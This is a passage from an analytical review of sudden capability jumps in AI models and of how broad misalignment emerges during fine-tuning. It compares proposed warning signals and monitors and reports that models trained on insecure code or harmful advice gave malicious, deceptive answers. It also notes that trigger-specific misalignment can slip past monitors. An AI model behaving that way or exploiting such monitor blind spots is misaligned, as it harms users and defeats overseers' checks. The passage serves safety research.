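Much of the jump here therefore comes from learning to give a valid answer rather than from knowing more history or law. The same may be true of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, which would be worth checking. This explanation seems less likely for the mathematics problems, which are not multiple choice.

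Physicists expect to see two groups whose shares change at a first-order transition. Zhao and colleagues also found a sharper boundary at a smaller size. Networks with one layer never managed the longer additions, however wide they were, and a successful group first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most networks succeed. A developer looking for the smallest size at which an ability is possible would miss it by training only one model at that size.

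### What a sigmoid fit can establish

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, listed for a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, makes a much stronger claim about the shape of these curves. It fits the scores for 12 capabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve such as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(x-T)}},$$

where $x$ is a measure of scale, $T$ is the threshold at which the score reaches a half, and $\gamma$ is the sharpness of the rise. The sigmoid won 47 of 48 comparisons and predicted new results four times as accurately as a power law. The complexity of the data accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the threshold, and the details of training accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in sharpness. Curves for different network designs also collapsed onto one curve, which explained 94 per cent of the variation.

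The good fit is unsurprising because a score that starts near 0 and ends near 1 has to be roughly S-shaped, whereas a simple power law has no ceiling. The magnetisation of a mean-field magnet in a small constant field also follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the temperature falls, even though the magnet has no transition at any size.

The collapse is not decisive evidence either. If each curve has its own threshold $T$ and sharpness $\gamma$, plotting the score against $\gamma(x-T)$ puts every perfect sigmoid on the same curve. When physicists collapse the curves for magnets of different sizes, they use one critical temperature and one set of exponents for all of them, which leaves much more room for the curves to fail to line up.

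Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match even produces a collapse with no transition at all. Rearranging it gives

$$\text{exact match} = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{N}{N_L}\right)^{-a}\right], \qquad N_L = c\,L^{1/a}.$$

Answer length changes only $N_L$, which acts as the threshold. The sharpness depends only on $a$, the rate at which the loss falls. If the loss falls as one over the square root of $N$, a ten-token answer reaches any given score at 100 times the size that a one-token answer needs, but the two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic scale. A suitable sigmoid stays within about 0.06 of that shape throughout, so noise in the scores would make it very hard to distinguish from the formula's curve. The formula also resembles the pattern that *Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports, in which the task sets the threshold and training sets the sharpness.

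It would help to have a second quantity to serve as the size of the system, because scale is already the control parameter on the horizontal axis. Answer length is one possibility. If exact-match curves became steeper on a logarithmic scale as answers got longer, the simple marking formula would be wrong, and some collective effect would be a more plausible explanation.

### Percolation

Lubana and colleagues propose a stricter definition of emergence than a steep rise in one score. Several tasks must improve together, at the same time as the model learns some structure in the data that helps with all of them. They argue that researchers need order parameters for these structures. In physics, for example, an order parameter based on the orientation of the bonds between particles can show when a crystal forms.

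One experiment used transformers trained on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, such as allowing "walk" with "man" but not with "telephone". Sentences rarely repeated during training, so the control parameter was the amount of data. Once a model had learned the grammar and the pairing rules, its scores on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

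To explain the timing, Lubana and colleagues compare learning to percolation, the process by which separate clusters in a network join up. Here, the network has entities (man, telephone) on one side and properties (walks, tall) on the other, with a link between each pair that has appeared together in training. With few links, the network has only small clusters. Past a critical number of links, one cluster contains a substantial share of the network. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model can then infer pairs that have not appeared in training, because chains of pairs that have appeared connect them.

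The critical number is easy to estimate if the links appear at random. Suppose there are $M$ entities and $K$ properties, and each possible link is present with probability $q$. An entity leads to about $qK$ properties, and each of those leads to about $qM$ entities. The cluster keeps growing if the product $q^2MK$ exceeds 1, so the critical number of links is

$$qMK = \sqrt{MK}.$$

With 1,000 entities and 1,000 properties, this is 1,000 links, or only 0.1 per cent of the possible pairs. With as many properties as entities, the share of the network in the largest cluster grows as follows in the infinite limit:

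| Links per entity | Share in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

This share is a proper order parameter, and the transition is continuous. The theory also makes predictions that a sigmoid fit does not. With four times as many properties, the model should need twice as many distinct pairs before it improves. Enlarging both sides of the network should make the bend sharper. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the point of emergence moves when they change the structure of the data. Their requirement that tasks improve together is also a reason to look more closely at Du and colleagues' four tests, which all began to improve at about the same loss.

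Applying the theory to ordinary language is much harder. Nobody has a list of the relevant entities and properties, and some words are thousands of times as common as others, so the links do not appear at random. The theory also does not directly match the original examples because, according to Wei and colleagues, many model families use the same number of training examples at every size. All the models in such a family are trained on the same links, so percolation can explain a jump between them only if larger models retain or use more of those links.

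### Using a score as a warning

The question matters for safety because emergent abilities suggest that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. Lubana and colleagues point out that risk-based proposals for regulating AI assume people can anticipate what a system will be able to do.

A developer can set a limit on a test score whether or not the score has a phase transition, but the choice of score affects how much warning the limit gives. If a harmful task takes ten steps and all must succeed, the success rate for the whole task is the right measure of the danger. By the earlier table, that rate would be only 0.11 when the model gets 80 per cent of the steps right, and halving the error rate twice, to 5 per cent per step, would raise it to 0.60. Tracking the individual steps would show the progress much earlier, provided that the steps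 are known and the real task requires the model to perform each of them.

How testers question the model also matters. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Below that scale, it was no better than asking for the answer directly. A large model could therefore pass a threshold when tested with written reasoning but stay below it otherwise. Later training can change the result too. Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion weights, but other researchers soon got a similar effect with 11 billion.

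This also makes it hard to find a boundary in a series of record scores from successive models. The models differ in size, data, design and training, and testers may change the prompts between models. A sudden rise is a good reason to examine the latest model, but it does not show which of these changes caused it. Training models of several sizes with the same method would separate some of the causes, and repeating the training with different random seeds at the most interesting sizes would show how much of the jump was due to chance.

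## The onset of broad misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is easier to study than a series of different models because developers can save copies of the model every few steps and test each one. Studies of fine-tuning have also come closest so far to producing a warning signal for unsafe changes in a model.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, which they named emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, the models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose, did not behave this way.

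The obvious order parameter is the share of misaligned answers. Researchers ask open questions and have a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Typically, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions selected afterwards, but 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance.

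### A single direction

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues scaled the experiment down, producing emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter.

An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. A layer with weight matrix $W$ then uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

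where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds $\alpha(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. The row $a$ sets how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and $b$ is the direction in which it pushes the network's activity. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

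Turner and colleagues tracked the direction of $b$, the gradient norm (the steepness of the loss) and the share of misaligned answers. They found that $b$ turned and the gradient norm peaked, and they linked the turn to a change in behaviour. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, places this transition in a narrow window of training.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) detect the turn by computing, at each step $t$, the cosine of the angle between $b_{t-5}-b_t$ and $b_{t+5}-b_t$. The cosine is −1 if $b$ moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it reverses. The calculation uses the checkpoint from step $t+5$, so it can only detect a turn five steps after it happens. A peak can also appear without a turn. If $b$ has stopped moving and only jitters at random, both differences contain the same jitter at step $t$,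 and the cosine averages about 0.5. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring very small movements.

The adapter's effect depends on both the length and the direction of $b$. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) describes an early phase in which an adapter's weights line up with a particular direction while they are still close to zero. The adapter may then already point in a harmful direction but be too weak to change many answers. Multiplying it by a constant greater than 1 before testing the model can reveal the harmful direction.

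Scaling can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer are $-6 + 10z$, where $z$ is the length of $b$ along the harmful direction:

| $z$ | Misaligned answers, normal adapter | Misaligned answers, adapter scaled up five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 1.1% | 82% |
| 0.20 | 1.8% | 98% |

Here $z$ rises in equal steps, yet the last column looks like a transition. A jump in a scaled-up model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a jump inside the network. Separate evidence for the internal jump has to come from the turn in $b$.

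### An attempt to repeat the result

Rao and colleagues looked for the same signals in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first phase. In later phases it had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm also spiked near step 200, but they regard that spike as spurious. They conclude that neither signal reliably coincides with a change in behaviour.

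This refutation is imperfect because the cosines come from the rank-1 adapter, while Rao and colleagues compare the spike with the share of misaligned answers from the rank-32 runs. The gradient norms also come from rank 32. They report no test with a scaled-up adapter. Still, anyone using the cosine as an alarm in the later phases would have had a great many false alarms.

A peak in the gradient norm could serve as a warning if it came before the change in behaviour. By Truong's account, Arnold and Lörch found that it does. But in Rao and colleagues' run, the gradient norm also spiked when the training data switched from risky to safe advice, so a peak does not show whether the model is becoming more or less aligned. A dissimilarity score likewise does not show whether alignment is what changed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch's estimate that alignment accounts for only about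 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour, and that it degrades last.

### How consistently a model plays a character

Another approach is to ask the fine-tuned model to play other people. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave each model 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each persona rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times over. For each statement $q$, let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, and let $\bar\sigma$ be the typical standard deviation when the same persona rates the same statement repeatedly. The two metrics are

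$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\tau_q, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}.$$

Susceptibility, $S$, measures how much the personas differ, and robustness, $R$, measures how consistent each one is. This susceptibility is not the quantity of the same name in physics. If two personas give a statement average ratings of 4 and 2, $\tau_q$ is 1. If their averages move to 5 and 0, $\tau_q$ is 2.5.

Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Training on insecure code raised $S$ by 70 per cent on average and lowered $R$ by 75 per cent. The rise in $S$ largely reflects more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, ratings of 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 per cent of answers. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU, so a loss of general ability does not explain the change.

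The matched models trained on secure code also lost 60 per cent of their $R$. A 75 per cent loss means four times as much scatter in repeated answers, and a 60 per cent loss means 2.5 times. A drop in $R$ is therefore mostly a sign of fine-tuning, harmful or not. $S$ is more specific to harmful fine-tuning, at least for code. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's $S$ rose by 88 per cent after insecure code and 1 per cent after secure code. But after harmful medical, financial or sports advice, two Qwen models' $S$ rose by only 4 to 16 per cent, and several of those increases are small compared with their standard errors.

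Neither metric has a natural threshold. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced both, model family accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in $R$, so a developer would have to compare each model with its own earlier state. Costa and Vicente measured only finished models and left tracking during training to future work. Such tracking would also take 30,000 one-token ratings per checkpoint, while Rao and colleagues measured misalignment directly with 400 answers.

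### Traits that change first

In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical answers, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. To track its behaviour during training, they had GPT-4.1-mini score the model every two steps for hallucination (making things up) and "evil" (intending to harm or manipulate).

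On the misaligned medical data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and evil rose later. The paper reports a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, and proposes hallucination as an early warning. However, the paper also places the onset of evil at steps 14 to 16, only 12 to 14 steps after hallucination began to rise, so the reported lead cannot be the gap between the two onsets. By step 20, the evil score had already reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one.

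Hallucination can also rise without evil. On the misaligned mathematical data, the hallucination score passed 60 while the evil score stayed near zero. We would expect a model trained on wrong answers to make things up more often, so the early rise may just show that the model is learning from its data. Park, Chauhan and Liu did not test whether stopping a run at the warning would have prevented the later harm.

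Sudden failures may also happen within a conversation, without any training. An exploratory experiment posted on an online forum followed 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14, the model had instructions never to use contractions, and in the other 12 the user tried to get past its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. The author classed 20 of these failures as sharp, and they came most often around turn 10. Variance did not rise beforehand, although critical slowing down predicts that it would.

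Snapshots of the network's activity were taken only every five turns, so a brief rise would have been easy to miss. A rule against contractions may also make failure look sudden, because a single "don't" breaks it. Activity at turn 5 predicted failure with 71.4 per cent accuracy. If that figure refers to the 14 contraction dialogues, ten predictions were correct, compared with nine if failure had been predicted every time.

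### Whether an alarm comes in time

The best evidence on warning time comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion weights and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they defined a direction as the average difference in the network's activity between instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the activity on 115 neutral prompts had moved along the seven directions. A statistical model calibrated on earlier runs used these seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers, and an alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

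On datasets not used for calibration, it missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. But it gave almost no advance warning:

| Alarm compared with the measured share passing 6% | Runs |
|---|---|
| At an earlier checkpoint | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| At a later checkpoint | 4 |

Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the alarm as a way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, since it takes little compute. None of the 12 runs that stayed below 6 per cent triggered it, a result the grokking alarms cannot match. However, all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which hardly changed the models. A harder test used safe and dangerous answers to matching questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, safe advice moved the activity 72 per cent as far as dangerous advice did, yet across all four models the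 alarm wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints.

A single number was much worse than seven together at identifying dangerous checkpoints. Using only the position along the main direction of movement missed 18.9 per cent of them, and using only the size of the adapter missed 50.2 per cent. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction, but 4 per cent of one run's answers were misaligned, compared with 29 per cent of the other's.

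An alarm that gives no advance warning can still be useful in fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint and lose only ten steps. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint with at least 90 per cent of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. They identified these checkpoints by testing behaviour after the runs had finished, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is safe. None of these studies used an internal measure to stop a live run. Going back would be too late if the model could already act on outside systems during training.

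### The five tests

| Measure | Separates the regimes | Differs from the score | Sharpens with size | Recurs | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a rank-1 adapter | Not in Rao and colleagues' runs | Yes | Untested | Not reliably | Yes, in the repeat |
| $S$ and $R$ | $S$ after insecure code, but less clearly after bad advice | Partly | Untested | Four model families | Yes |
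| Hallucination score | No, it also rises without evil | Yes | Untested | One model | No |
| Seven trait directions | Yes | Yes | Untested | Four models, with limits | Yes |

Nobody has shown that the onset sharpens with size, and it is unclear which measure of size to use. Adapter rank is a poor choice. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), raising the rank made a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights learn insecure code more precisely and become less broadly misaligned. Smaller models did not show the same effect at low rank. The onset may also not be a transition in the strict sense. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most cases misalignment rises steadily, with some fluctuations, as the logarithm of the training loss falls.

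How consistently misalignment appears depends heavily on the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, on average 39 per cent of the way through, and stopping early enough to prevent this always reduced task performance by more than a tenth. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds more misalignment when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts. Rao and colleagues found that the length of the answers also matters. A few safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further harmful training, but the protection disappeared once the safe answers were as short as the risky ones.

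The choice of judge seems to matter less for classifying a run as safe or dangerous than for exact scores. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, all 36 runs kept the same label. Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between two judges on individual answers (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The exact step at which a run crosses a threshold could therefore depend on the judge.

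Emergent misalignment occurs in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as well as in small open models, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide the intermediate checkpoints needed to study the onset. The internal signals that Rao's and Nghiem's groups tracked come from models with at most 14 billion weights, and they do not always transfer to other models. Nghiem and colleagues' main monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until they recalibrated the monitor, after which it missed 16 per cent. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start.

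Another problem is that calibration relies on the share of misaligned answers to standard questions, which can miss misalignment that only certain topics trigger. In notes to a podcast episode, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Such a model would give few misaligned answers to the standard questions throughout training, so a monitor calibrated on those answers would classify the run as safe.
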